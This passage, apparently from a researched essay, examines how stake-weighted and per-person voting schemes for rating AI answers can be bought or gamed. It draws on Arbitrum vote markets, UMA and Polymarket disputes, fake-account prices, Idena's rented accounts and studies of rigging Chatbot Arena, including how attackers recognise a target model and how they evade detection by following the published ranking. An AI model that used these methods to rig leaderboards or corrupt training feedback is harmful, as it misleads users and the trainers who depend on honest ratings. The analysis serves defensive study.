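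Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker trying to pass a plainly harmful proposal in Arbitrum DAO would need about 200 million votes. They don't consider the risk particularly high, because vote markets and lenders together could supply only about 75 million. But in the election, Schiarizzi started with 7 million votes and needed only about 34 million more to overtake Frisson, less than half of what was available to rent or borrow. A vote on one AI answer would probably attract even less opposition, since few people would notice the purchase or organize a response.

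### Why Arbitrum didn't ban vote buying

Delegates who wanted restrictions worried mainly about legitimacy. Some argued in *DAO Discussion* that people would stop trusting the DAO if seats appeared to be for sale, and that people who rented votes could influence its decisions without caring what happened to the network afterwards. Others pointed out that Arbitrum already limited how many votes candidates could cast for themselves, and wanted the same limits to apply to votes that candidates bought.

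Opponents of a ban said ARB holders have a right to delegate their votes to anyone, including a company that sells those votes. They also expected a ban to push the trade into private channels, where nobody could respond to it. Several preferred limiting how many votes one voter could give a single candidate, or paying holders for delegating to active voters.

A ban on vote buying would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can buy votes through an anonymous account and buyers' motives vary. A participant in *DAO Discussion* suggested that someone might buy votes for the weakest candidate to sabotage a committee. An enforcer would have to trace the buyer, establish any connection to a candidate, and decide whether an unusual vote was corrupt or sincere. A company checking AI ratings would face the same difficulty, because a rater who was paid to prefer one poem can claim to like it.

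Open markets for votes may give people little time to respond. LobbyFi told CryptoSlate that it announces which votes are for sale and gives the market time to react. blockful's *Governance Security* describes how a governance company later bought LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ETH to test Arbitrum's defenses. The votes were for an election to Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. In the discussion that followed, however, one reader believed that LobbyFi had opened the sale immediately before the purchase.

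The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, left the decision to the DAO, according to Digital Money Box's *Lobby Finance Vote-Buying on Arbitrum Raises Alarms Over DAO Security*. In July 2025 the DAO approved Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* (2025) with 90.8 percent of the vote. The proposal removed the limit on candidates voting for themselves but didn't ban vote buying.

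Under the old rule, a candidate in a three-seat election could give themselves at most 33 percent of their votes, and no more than they gave any other candidate. Entropy, a company that works for the DAO, argued that vote markets had made the rule impossible to enforce, because a candidate could send money to a new account and buy votes there. Candidates who obeyed the rule were at a disadvantage. In the committee's next election, in July 2026, one candidate openly reported giving themselves 50 percent of their votes.

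Arbitrum has since tried a narrower rule for the council that oversees its investments in games. *2026 AGV Council Elections* requires a second vote if a candidate won only because of votes from a vote-buying platform. If token holders do not confirm the winner, the seat goes to the next eligible candidate. Buyers can still pay for votes, but their candidate may not get the seat. The rule works only if the organizers know which votes came from such a platform.

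### Dark DAOs

A private market could remove that knowledge. A 2018 post on Hacking Distributed introduced the term "Dark DAO" for a hidden organization that buys votes. It presented a simple, working vote-buying attack on CarbonVote, a system in which people vote with the cryptocurrency they hold. It also argued that special hardware would allow much stronger attacks, even against advanced voting systems.

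Secret ballots normally make votes hard to buy because the buyer cannot check whether a seller took the money and voted differently. Sellers also worry that the buyer will refuse to pay after they vote.

Some computer chips can run a program that the computer's owner can't read or alter, and can prove to outsiders which program is running. A Dark DAO could use such a chip to control how its members vote and to pay them automatically. Buyers and sellers would need to trust the program and the chip's manufacturer, but not each other. Everyone else would see only ordinary votes from apparently unconnected accounts.

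Colebrander and Nave report that researchers from Cornell Tech and IC3, a blockchain research group, have built working prototypes of Dark DAOs. Colebrander and Nave found no sign of one operating in Arbitrum. They also searched 69 proposals and more than 42,000 wallets for groups that voted alike. Among wallets that had voted on more than ten proposals, no two had identical voting records. With a looser search, they found 895 wallets that agreed at least 80 percent of the time and together held 8.5 percent of all delegated ARB. They attribute this agreement to shared views.

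A search like this can find accounts that repeatedly vote together, but it would probably miss a buyer who used different sellers each time or bought votes only once. AI ratings would be even harder to check, because honest raters who see one good answer and one bad one will usually agree. If a buyer paid only for close comparisons and let the sellers rate everything else honestly, the sellers' records would look much like those of other careful raters.

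## Voters who profit from the outcome: UMA and Polymarket

The third premise behind stake weighting is that controlling a vote costs more than it returns. This is hardest to guarantee when voters can bet on the outcome, because a voter who already gains from the result doesn't need to be paid for their vote. Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events, is a good test of this premise. When its users disagree about what happened, holders of the UMA token vote on the answer, and some of them have bets on the same question.

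### When an attack pays

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, state the condition for a secure vote. Let W be the value of the tokens that voters have at stake, α the share of the vote needed to win, and G the most that attackers could gain from a wrong result. The vote is secure if

α · W ≥ G.

UMA requires 65 percent of the vote. If attackers could gain $10 million, voters would need to have about $15.4 million at stake.

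This assumes that attackers lose all the tokens they vote with. On UMA nobody ranks above the voters, so a dishonest majority keeps its tokens and even collects the penalties that honest voters pay for losing. Its main loss is any fall in the token's price. If the price falls by a fraction d, the condition becomes

d · α · W ≥ G.

If the fall is 20 percent, the same $15.4 million deters only attacks that would gain less than $2 million. Attackers who rented their votes wouldn't bear even that loss.

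Vote buyers on Steemit could never collect more than the site's daily rewards, but bets have no such limit. Once the true answer is nearly certain, shares in the wrong answer sell for almost nothing. Suppose attackers buy a million of them at 2 cents each. A winning share pays $1, so a wrong ruling would turn their $20,000 into $1 million. Their possible winnings depend on how much other people have bet, and the amount staked in UMA doesn't grow to match.

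The same tokens also secure every vote held at the same time. Suppose voters have staked $10 million, and attackers could gain $5 million from each of three disputed markets. Under the first formula, each market is secure by itself, because controlling its vote takes 65 percent of the stake, which puts $6.5 million at risk. But a group with that share could corrupt all three markets and gain $15 million while risking the same $6.5 million.

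Liu and colleagues applied the first condition to 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. They estimated G as the money tied up in unsettled bets at the time of the challenge. In 24 markets, less than 1 percent of the total, even the combined stake of all UMA's voters was too small. This estimate of G is high, since attackers would have to own every share on the losing side to gain that much. But the test also assumes that attackers lose their whole stake and attack only one market at a time.

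### How a dispute reaches UMA's voters

After an event, someone proposes an outcome on Polymarket and posts a bond, typically $750. The outcome stands unless someone challenges it in time by posting an equal bond. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the dispute process from blockchain records and the underlying code. The first challenge cancels the proposal and starts a new round, and a later challenge can send the question to UMA's token holders.

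Each staked token carries one vote. Voters submit sealed votes and then reveal them, which takes 48 to 96 hours according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Losing voters forfeit part of their stake to the winners, so voters have the usual incentive to follow the expected majority.

UMA seals votes to prevent copying, but its voters debate cases openly on Discord, a chat platform, while trading on Polymarket continues. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken about the Iran war, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On March 29, a voter with roughly 10 percent of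 the vote announced a "Yes" vote on Discord. This was apparently the only reason the market's estimated chance of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5 percent.

A large voter could profit from such an announcement without changing the ruling. Suppose the voter buys 100,000 "Yes" shares at 50 cents, announces a "Yes" vote and sells at 90 cents. The voter makes $40,000 and can still vote "No" to avoid a penalty. Nothing in Devor's account suggests that the actual voter did this. But the security condition doesn't cover this kind of profit, because it includes only the gain from a wrong result.

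### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed resolving it as "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA's voters accepted it. Jakobson, in *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, attributes the result to a large token holder.

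*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) uses the case to illustrate how one large holder can influence the rest. Voters who see a large holder back the wrong answer early may vote for it too, because they fear a penalty for being in the minority. An attacker may therefore need much less than the 65 percent of the vote that the formula assumes. For example, an attacker with 30 percent wins if holders of another 35 percent go along out of fear.

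Liu and colleagues call the ruling a security failure. They show that a wrong answer won, but they don't trace the winning shares to particular voters, so they don't establish that anyone voted for it to collect on a bet.

### The Strategy bitcoin sale

A larger dispute in 2026 was about how to interpret a market's question. Traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin as an investment, would sell any by May 31. Trading exceeded $60 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, but didn't disclose the sale until June 1.

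On June 1, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Traders challenged two proposed "No" outcomes, which sent the question to a UMA vote. On June 3, about 98.6 percent of the voting power went to "No", as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports.

Those who had bet on "Yes" had a reasonable case. A trader quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* argued that ordinary users would take "sells any Bitcoin by May 31" to mean that the sale, not its disclosure, had to happen by that date. Galaxy Research, which analyzes cryptocurrency markets, objected that a rule added after people had traded shouldn't override the original one.

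The near-unanimous vote doesn't prove who was right, because a voter who privately favored "Yes" could expect others to follow Polymarket's note and would have lost part of their stake by voting against the majority. One trader complained that UMA's voters were "forced to ratify" the outcome because Polymarket had written it into the rules. In the Trump–Xi market, too, dozens of voters switched after Polymarket published a clarification, and the market resolved to "No".

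Polymarket can tell UMA voters how to read a question, but it can't override their vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications from the creators of markets. Most came before anyone had proposed an outcome, although many traders may already have bet by then. Clear rules leave large token holders less ambiguity to exploit, but late clarifications give much of the voters' power to whoever writes them.

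### Who votes, and what they have bet on

Several analyses have found that a few wallets hold most of UMA's voting power. Chepkova (2026) reports on a Wall Street Journal investigation based on blockchain data in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* describes a similar analysis by Bloomberg.

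| Analysis | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Votes in individual disputes | The ten largest wallets held more than half of the vote in most disputes |
| Bloomberg | More than 6,400 addresses that voted over three years | Nine wallets held half of the voting power |
| Rahman and colleagues | UMA's voting records | Five wallets held 45.6 percent, and 13 held more than 65 percent |

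BitcoinWorld also says that the nine wallets control a "majority" and effectively have the final say. Half the vote falls short of the 65 percent needed to win but is more than enough to block any other answer. As on Bittensor, one person may own several of the wallets, but one wallet can also vote on behalf of many people. *Strange Judges* (2026) describes UMA.rocks, a startup whose committee votes with tokens that others delegate to it and casts about 8 percent of the votes in recent disputes.

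The Journal also linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, though having an account doesn't mean a voter had bet on the question being decided. In roughly one in five disputes, the Journal found at least one voter with a financial stake in the outcome.

Barron's found a much higher rate. Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA had decided in a recent four-month period and used an AI coding tool to search blockchain records for voters who also had bets. Such voters appeared in 36 of the markets, or 72 percent, and in every case their votes matched their bets.

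Chance can't explain the gap between 20 and 72 percent, since a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The two newspapers probably covered different periods or linked wallets to accounts in different ways. Either could also have missed voters who bet through a wallet with no visible link to the one they voted with, so the Journal's figure is better read as a minimum.

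### Are these voters dishonest?

A voter who bets on "Yes" and then votes "Yes" may be corrupt, or may have read the rules carefully and reached the same conclusion both times. Barron's results fit both explanations.

Nobody in the sample voted against their own bet, but this is only weak evidence of dishonesty. Honest bettors sometimes change their minds, but trading continues during the vote, so they can sell their shares before voting. It is therefore plausible that they would vote against their own bet only 1 percent of the time. At that rate, with one honest bettor voting in each of the 36 markets, the chance of finding no mismatch would be about 70 percent (0.99³⁶). At a rate of 5 percent, it would be about 16 percent (0.95³⁶).

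Comparing voters with and without bets in the same dispute would give better evidence, especially when the bettors are on the losing side. Researchers could also check whether voters bought their shares before or after the dispute began. Someone who buys cheap shares in an unlikely answer during a dispute and then campaigns for it looks more suspicious than someone who bet months earlier.

DL News found that prominent members of a Discord channel for Polymarket traders had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost money on them. One of these traders, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven recent disputes. Kylasa denied wrongdoing and said that members regularly disagreed about outcomes. The traders' record could reflect influence over voters or skill at trading.

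Some voters defend betting on the questions they decide. UMA.rocks dismissed a committee member known as Scout after allegations of manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted regularly voting on markets while holding bets on them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest" who spend "five minutes max" on research.

This is the "skin in the game" argument, but Scout does the research because of the bet, not the UMA stake. If Scout is right, the stake alone motivates about five minutes of care. A bet is a poor substitute for the stake because it rewards finding the correct answer only until it is placed, after which the trader profits from a particular answer whether or not it is correct.

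Wen, Zhou and Huang's *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) provides a partial outside check on the rulings. They gave five language models the rules of 259 disputed markets and let them search the web for information published before the final decision. The best model agreed with the official outcome 89.6 percent of the time, and the worst 71.4 percent.

High agreement suggests that most rulings are defensible, but the models may have found market prices or news reports that predicted the ruling. The sample also included markets with only one challenge, so some outcomes may never have gone to a UMA vote. And a high average cannot rule out corruption in the few markets where it would be most profitable.

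### UMA's defense

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that votes from people with bets "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". But excluding those votes from the count doesn't remove the influence that large holders have on other voters when they announce their choice, as in the Trump–Xi market.

A large enough bet on the outcome can outweigh the penalty for voting with the minority, although Polymarket told Barron's that slashing gives voters strong reasons to be honest "regardless of any external position". Suppose a voter has $1 million of UMA at stake and would lose 0.1 percent, or $1,000, for being in the minority. The voter also holds shares that pay $200,000 if the answer is "Yes". If voting "Yes" raises the chance of that result by 5 percentage points, the vote is worth $10,000 to the voter, ten times the penalty.

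Polymarket also points out that only 0.21 percent of its markets led to a UMA vote over the past 12 months. Other figures are higher because they count challenges, and the first challenge doesn't lead to a vote. Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1 percent, and Kota gives about 1.5 percent.

But disputed markets are much larger than average. Market Briefs reports close to 2,000 a year, with roughly $5 billion at stake, or about $2.5 million each. Kota puts Polymarket's total trading volume for 2025 at just over $33 billion. It would have been more than $2 trillion if disputed markets were 0.21 percent of all markets and typical in size. An attacker can also force a vote on a chosen market by challenging two correct proposals, which would cost only about $1,500 in lost bonds.

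The number of votes is also rising. Devor counted 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. By May, UMA's token had fallen 98 percent from its 2021 peak to 51 cents, and all the tokens together were worth about $46 million. Rahman and colleagues warn that a successful attack could lower the price further and make the next attack cheaper.

UMA has restricted who may propose outcomes. Its current system can limit proposals to approved addresses, although Polymarket's instructions still say that anyone may propose. Nechepurenko leaves open how consistently UMA has enforced the restriction. The restriction should reduce careless proposals, the most common problem. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54 percent had ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. But the restriction doesn't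 stop people from voting on their own bets.

Polymarket has sometimes disagreed with UMA's rulings. In 2024 it publicly questioned a UMA vote on whether Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency token, as DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token* reports. Devor describes one case in which Polymarket refunded traders because it disagreed with UMA. Such refunds compensate the losing traders but leave the winners with their profits.

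Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA, and its competitor Kalshi decides disputes itself. The international site, which has most of Polymarket's trading, still relies on token holders. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in May and indicated that improvements were coming. But Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, had paused the governance reforms it promised, according to CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. In July a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's process was open to manipulation (Vigna 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). In early December, after traders had challenged two proposed outcomes, Polymarket began a final review of a market on bitcoin wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's anonymous creator (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract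 on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

### When a developer profits from the score

A rater of AI answers can have the same conflict of interest without placing a bet. If a public ranking depends on stake-weighted ratings, a developer whose model comes first may win customers or investors. The developer, or anyone who owns shares in it, could buy tokens and vote for its model. If the ratings are used to train a model, a business that wants the model to recommend its products has a similar reason to vote.

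The possible gain is also harder to estimate than on Polymarket, where the blockchain records how much people have bet. There is no such record of what a developer expects to earn from a better score, so the organizer of a rating scheme can't work out how much stake would make it secure. At July 2026 prices, even if every Reppo token were at stake and attackers lost everything they voted with, attackers with a simple majority would risk only about $1.25 million, which is less than a single large sales contract could be worth.

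Journalists could compare UMA votes with bets because both were recorded on public blockchains. A rater's job, investments or private agreement with a developer would usually leave no such record. A rater who prefers their employer's model may also sincerely think it is better, just as an honest trader may bet and vote the same way.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer above the voters. Anyone could appeal a result, and voters who backed a clearly wrong answer would lose their stake, even if they were in the majority. Using past Polymarket disputes, they estimate that if checking the answer cost each voter about a dollar, about $120 in rewards would attract enough voters for 99 percent of the markets that had enough stake available.

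That is cheap for a market worth millions, but it is far too expensive to use on every AI comparison, as is an appeal on Kleros. The proposal also works only when a question has a definite answer. A reviewer could run two pieces of code and penalize everyone who voted for the one that fails, but would have no basis for taking anyone's stake over the two goldfish poems.

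## Fake accounts and one person, one vote

Fake accounts add no voting power if weight is strictly proportional to stake. This is the first of the four premises behind stake weighting, and the easiest to defend. Under equal weighting, fake accounts do add voting power, so the system needs a way to tell whether two accounts belong to different people.

### Why an open pool can't count people

Douceur studied this problem in 2002 for computer networks whose members know one another only through messages. There are three ways to check that two unfamiliar accounts belong to different people. A trusted authority can vouch for them, existing members can do so, or the network can test them directly.

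To test directly whether two accounts belong to different people, a network has to set a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But each puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in the same minute and pass as 1,000 people. The network also has to test everyone at once, or the attacker can use the same computer to pass under one name after another.

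Vouching fails when members collude. If a pool admits anyone whom five members recommend, five colluding members can admit as many fake accounts as they like. An attacker who can pass the direct test five times can do this alone.

Locking tokens is also a direct test, and it solves the timing problem because the same token can't back two accounts at once. People with more resources still have an advantage. Someone with 1,000 times the minimum stake could appear as 1,000 raters, and stake weighting gives that person the same power in a single account. Fake accounts become useless under stake weighting because it counts tokens instead of people.

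Counting people therefore requires a trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the most commonly cited solution, but notes that Douceur gave no method for making sure each person gets only one identity.

### Why weight has to be proportional to stake

Suppose a scheme gives an account with x tokens the voting weight f(x). If splitting or merging accounts must never change the total weight, then

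f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for any two amounts x and y. An account with two tokens must have twice the weight of an account with one, and an account with n tokens must have n times the weight. Two accounts with half a token each must add up to an account with one token, so half a token has half the weight. The same reasoning covers every other fraction. As long as extra tokens never reduce an account's weight, the only rule that fits is

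f(x) = c · x,

where c is the weight of one token. Any other rule will sometimes reward people for splitting their tokens or for combining them.

| Rule | Weight of 100 tokens in one account | Weight of 100 tokens in a hundred accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 1 | 100 |
| Square root of the stake | 10 | 100 |
| Stake, up to 20 tokens per account | 20 | 100 |
| Stake | 100 | 100 |
| Square of the stake | 10,000 | 100 |

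The square-root rule reduces the influence of wealth if each person has only one account. Someone with 100 tokens then has ten times the weight of someone with one token, instead of a hundred times. Splitting the tokens evenly among a hundred accounts restores the full advantage. Quadratic voting has the same weakness, as does the cap on each wallet's stake that Lui and Sun proposed for Bittensor.

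Weighting votes by the square of the stake encourages people to pool their tokens. Two people with 50 tokens each have a combined weight of 5,000 if they vote separately, and 10,000 if one of them votes with all the tokens.

Even small departures from proportional weighting can reward users who split their holdings across accounts. The tiny amount that Steemit adds for each vote does this slightly, and a sign-up bonus for raters would have a similar effect. A trainer who wants wealth to count less than proportionally has to know which accounts belong to the same person, which stake weighting was supposed to make unnecessary.

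### What a fake account costs

Many websites try to limit fake accounts by texting a code to each new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards charge a fee to receive the code for someone else. Researchers at Cambridge track these fees daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, and describe the market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025. A verification cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face stricter identity rules. Prices varied by platform, from 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial",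 The Jerusalem Post reports.

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. If a buyer pays 26 cents for every attempt, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents from the second. The buyer may also have to replace accounts that the platform later bans.

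At these prices, a token holder can afford to get around a square-root rule. A holder of 10,000 tokens has a weight of 100 with one account. Spreading the tokens over a hundred accounts raises the weight to 1,000, and a hundred American verifications would cost about $26.

Japan's prices suggest that regulation can make fake accounts much more expensive. But if a rating pool accepts people from anywhere, an attacker can register accounts in a cheaper country, such as Russia, and use them to rate answers written for Japanese users.

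### Moving a model up Chatbot Arena

Driss and colleagues' data came from Arena, a comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Anyone can vote, all votes count equally, and voters do not know which two models they are comparing. Arena uses all the votes to fit one Bradley-Terry score per model, then ranks the models by score.

Several research groups have simulated attacks on Arena's ranking using its past votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers and used records of 1.7 million votes. They conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took 1,236 and 3,125. The other six took between 163 and 903.

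The simulated attacker needed 3,127 votes to move the fifth-placed model to first. It voted only on comparisons that seemed to include that model, so it had to go through about 206,000 comparisons, or 66 for each vote.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach. Arena calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the rank of the target, the model the attacker wants to promote. With 20,000 comparisons, an attacker who voted in all of them raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only in those that included the target.

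Those figures are for an attacker who always knows which models are competing. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was about five places for an attacker with the full voting records and three for one who had only the published scores. Arena releases part of its data so that anyone can audit the ranking, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), but the same data could help an attacker.

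The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 added votes, or 2 percent of the total.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. According to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), Arena's main text ranking had about 5.8 million votes in April 2026. Two percent of that is about 116,000. Arena's smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the dataset in the study.

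A large vote total doesn't protect every model equally. In the data Huang and colleagues used, the lowest-ranked model they examined had 2,443 votes, and 381 more votes were enough to raise it four places. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says a new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. New models are therefore probably much easier to move than established ones.

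All these attacks depend on recognizing which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues could identify a chosen model with about 95 percent accuracy. Fleisig and colleagues were right more than 80 percent of the time for models with public parameters, but only about 40 to 50 percent of the time for others.

A model's supporters can manipulate the ranking even if every vote is honest, because visitors choose their own prompts. Supporters can ask many questions of a kind the model handles unusually well, for example in a particular language. Fleisig and colleagues found that this could raise a model by up to 15 places. Checking that every voter is a real and separate person wouldn't prevent it, and neither would requiring a stake. Arena could reduce the effect by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

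### Making each vote more expensive

Huang and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as

accounts × price per account + comparisons × price per comparison + preparation.

Without defenses, an attacker could carry out the whole attack from a single account and would pay little beyond the estimated $440 for preparation. If Arena limited each account to 100 comparisons, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 2,060 accounts. Verifying them by phone would cost about $540 at the American price or about $10,200 at the Japanese price, either of which an AI company could easily afford.

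Raising the price of each comparison has a much larger effect. If Arena ignored prompts that somebody had already used, the attacker would have to prepare new ones, which Huang and colleagues estimate would cost about $2.20 each. For 206,000 comparisons, that comes to roughly $450,000. A company promoting its own model might avoid much of this expense because it can recognize that model's answers more easily.

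Arena can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. But an attacker can look like an ordinary voter by following the published ranking whenever the target model isn't involved. Huang and colleagues could detect this by adding random errors to the published ranking, since attackers who relied on it would repeat the errors. Larger errors improved detection but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

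Min and colleagues tried discarding votes in which a model lost despite a past record that made it likely to win. Their two best attacks still raised a model six or seven places under the strictest filter, compared with nine or ten under the loosest. Such a filter also removes honest votes from people who saw a weaker model give the better answer, and a trainer would especially want to keep those votes.

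When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Arena already had bot detection and usage limits, and was adding logins and further checks. It knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The flagged votes in Driss and colleagues' later experiments show that Arena attracts abuse, though not necessarily from people trying to promote a particular model.

None of these defenses can stop an attacker who hires many real people to cast a few votes each. Huang and colleagues consider this almost impossible to prevent.

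### Proving that each account is a different person

Proof of personhood systems try to give each person exactly one account, often without learning who the person is. The largest is World ID, formerly part of a project called Worldcoin. As Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet* describes, a person visits a scanning device called an Orb, which checks that they are a living human and converts their image into a code. If the code is new, World ID adds the person to its list. The person can later prove they are on the list without revealing which entry is theirs.

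World ID's users have to trust the Orb and the organization behind it, so the system still has a central authority. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) observe that most systems meant to give people control of their own digital identity rely on claims signed by trusted third parties. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) also start with credentials from trusted authorities, and use cryptography to protect the holders' privacy.

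Another system, Proof of Humanity, requires applicants to submit a video and a deposit, and at least one existing member must vouch for them (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024, *Compressed to 0*). Any member can then challenge the application, in which case a stake-weighted Kleros jury decides whether the applicant counts as a person.

Even a perfect check can't stop people from selling their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers were offering World ID verifications on Chinese social media and shopping sites, using credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also mention an allegation that the price was once $30, which would be more than a hundred times the price of an American phone verification. These reports don't show how many accounts were sold or whether $30 was typical.

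A system can make account sales riskier by letting the original owner cancel an account after selling it, or by checking regularly that the same person still controls it. But the owner can pass those checks and let someone else use the account between checks. The best evidence of this comes from Idena.

### Idena's hidden operators

Idena is a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal reward. To keep an account, a person had to solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed the same images in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Everyone took the test at the same time, every one to three weeks, which meets Douceur's requirement to test all accounts at once. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that even exceptionally quick people could maintain only two or three accounts.

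Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20 percent of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money closed the account. A buyer therefore risked the seller withdrawing the money and closing the account after the sale. During the period Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, which ended in May 2022, these measures kept out bots and discouraged sales. The researchers warn that newer AI models may be able to solve the puzzles.

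People began renting out their accounts instead. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people who took the tests for payment in local currency. The operator controlled their accounts and collected the rewards. Some operators distributed altered software that hid the account keys, which work like passwords, from the people taking the tests.

The business was profitable because Idena's rewards were high compared with local wages. An account typically earned $2 to $14 per test for about half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that half an hour at the median local wage was worth about 36 cents in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. An operator could therefore pay more than the local wage and still keep much of the reward, so Idena's rewards in effect funded the takeover of its own accounts.

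In March 2021, Idena tried to make these groups visible by letting accounts officially join a pool. Pools saved operators the expense of running separate software for every account, and they grew quickly.

| Share of all accounts | June 2021 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accounts | 62% | 27% |
| Accounts in pools of more than 15 | 22% | 61% |

Idena peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. All showed signs that the operator held the members' keys, such as many accounts acting at the same moment and sending their earnings to one address. Payments between pools suggested that the 31 belonged to 23 operators. In May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40 percent of all accounts and the distribution of about 48 percent of the rewards. Three of them controlled 19 percent of the accounts.

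Ohlhaver and colleagues call most members "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given away. That lack of understanding is harder to establish than the operators' control of the accounts. The largest operators in Russia and Indonesia, who had about 14 percent of the accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take the tests, and an Egyptian operator's video showed children. But some members may have known what they were doing and preferred to let someone else handle the technical work. This hardly matters for a vote, since the operator controls the account either way.

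Nikulin co-founded Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman own its tokens. Their findings reflect badly on Idena's original design but also help justify the one that replaced it.

### When a pool gets one vote

Idena gave each official pool one vote, however many accounts it contained, so the 23 operators did not have 40 percent of the votes. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts had 61 percent of the accounts but only about 2.4 percent of the votes, while independent accounts had about 89 percent of the votes. That month, the independent members used their majority to change Idena's rules so that rewards depend partly on stake but grow less than proportionally with it. Like any such rule, this works only if Idena can still tell its members apart.

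Counting each pool once protected Idena because pool operators cared more about money than votes. Joining an official pool cut their costs, so they accepted the loss of voting power. An operator who wanted to control a vote could have kept the accounts separate, or withdrawn them from the pool and regained their votes after three more tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw nobody do this, but they expect future operators to hide their connections once there is a penalty for being caught.

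Someone buying influence over AI ratings would want the votes, so they would have a strong reason to keep the accounts separate. They would also need many more sellers than a buyer in a stake-weighted vote would. LobbyFi got most of its votes from a single wallet, whereas the Russian operator on Idena had to find and pay hundreds of people. Recruiting so many people takes time and increases the risk that somebody will reveal the scheme, but an operator who has already built such a group can rent it out repeatedly.

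Proof of personhood checks only that a person was present for the test. In an AI rating scheme, a member could pass the test every two weeks and let the operator's software submit all the ratings. The trainer would then have one verified account per person, but none of the ratings would be human judgments.

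## Recruited raters and user feedback

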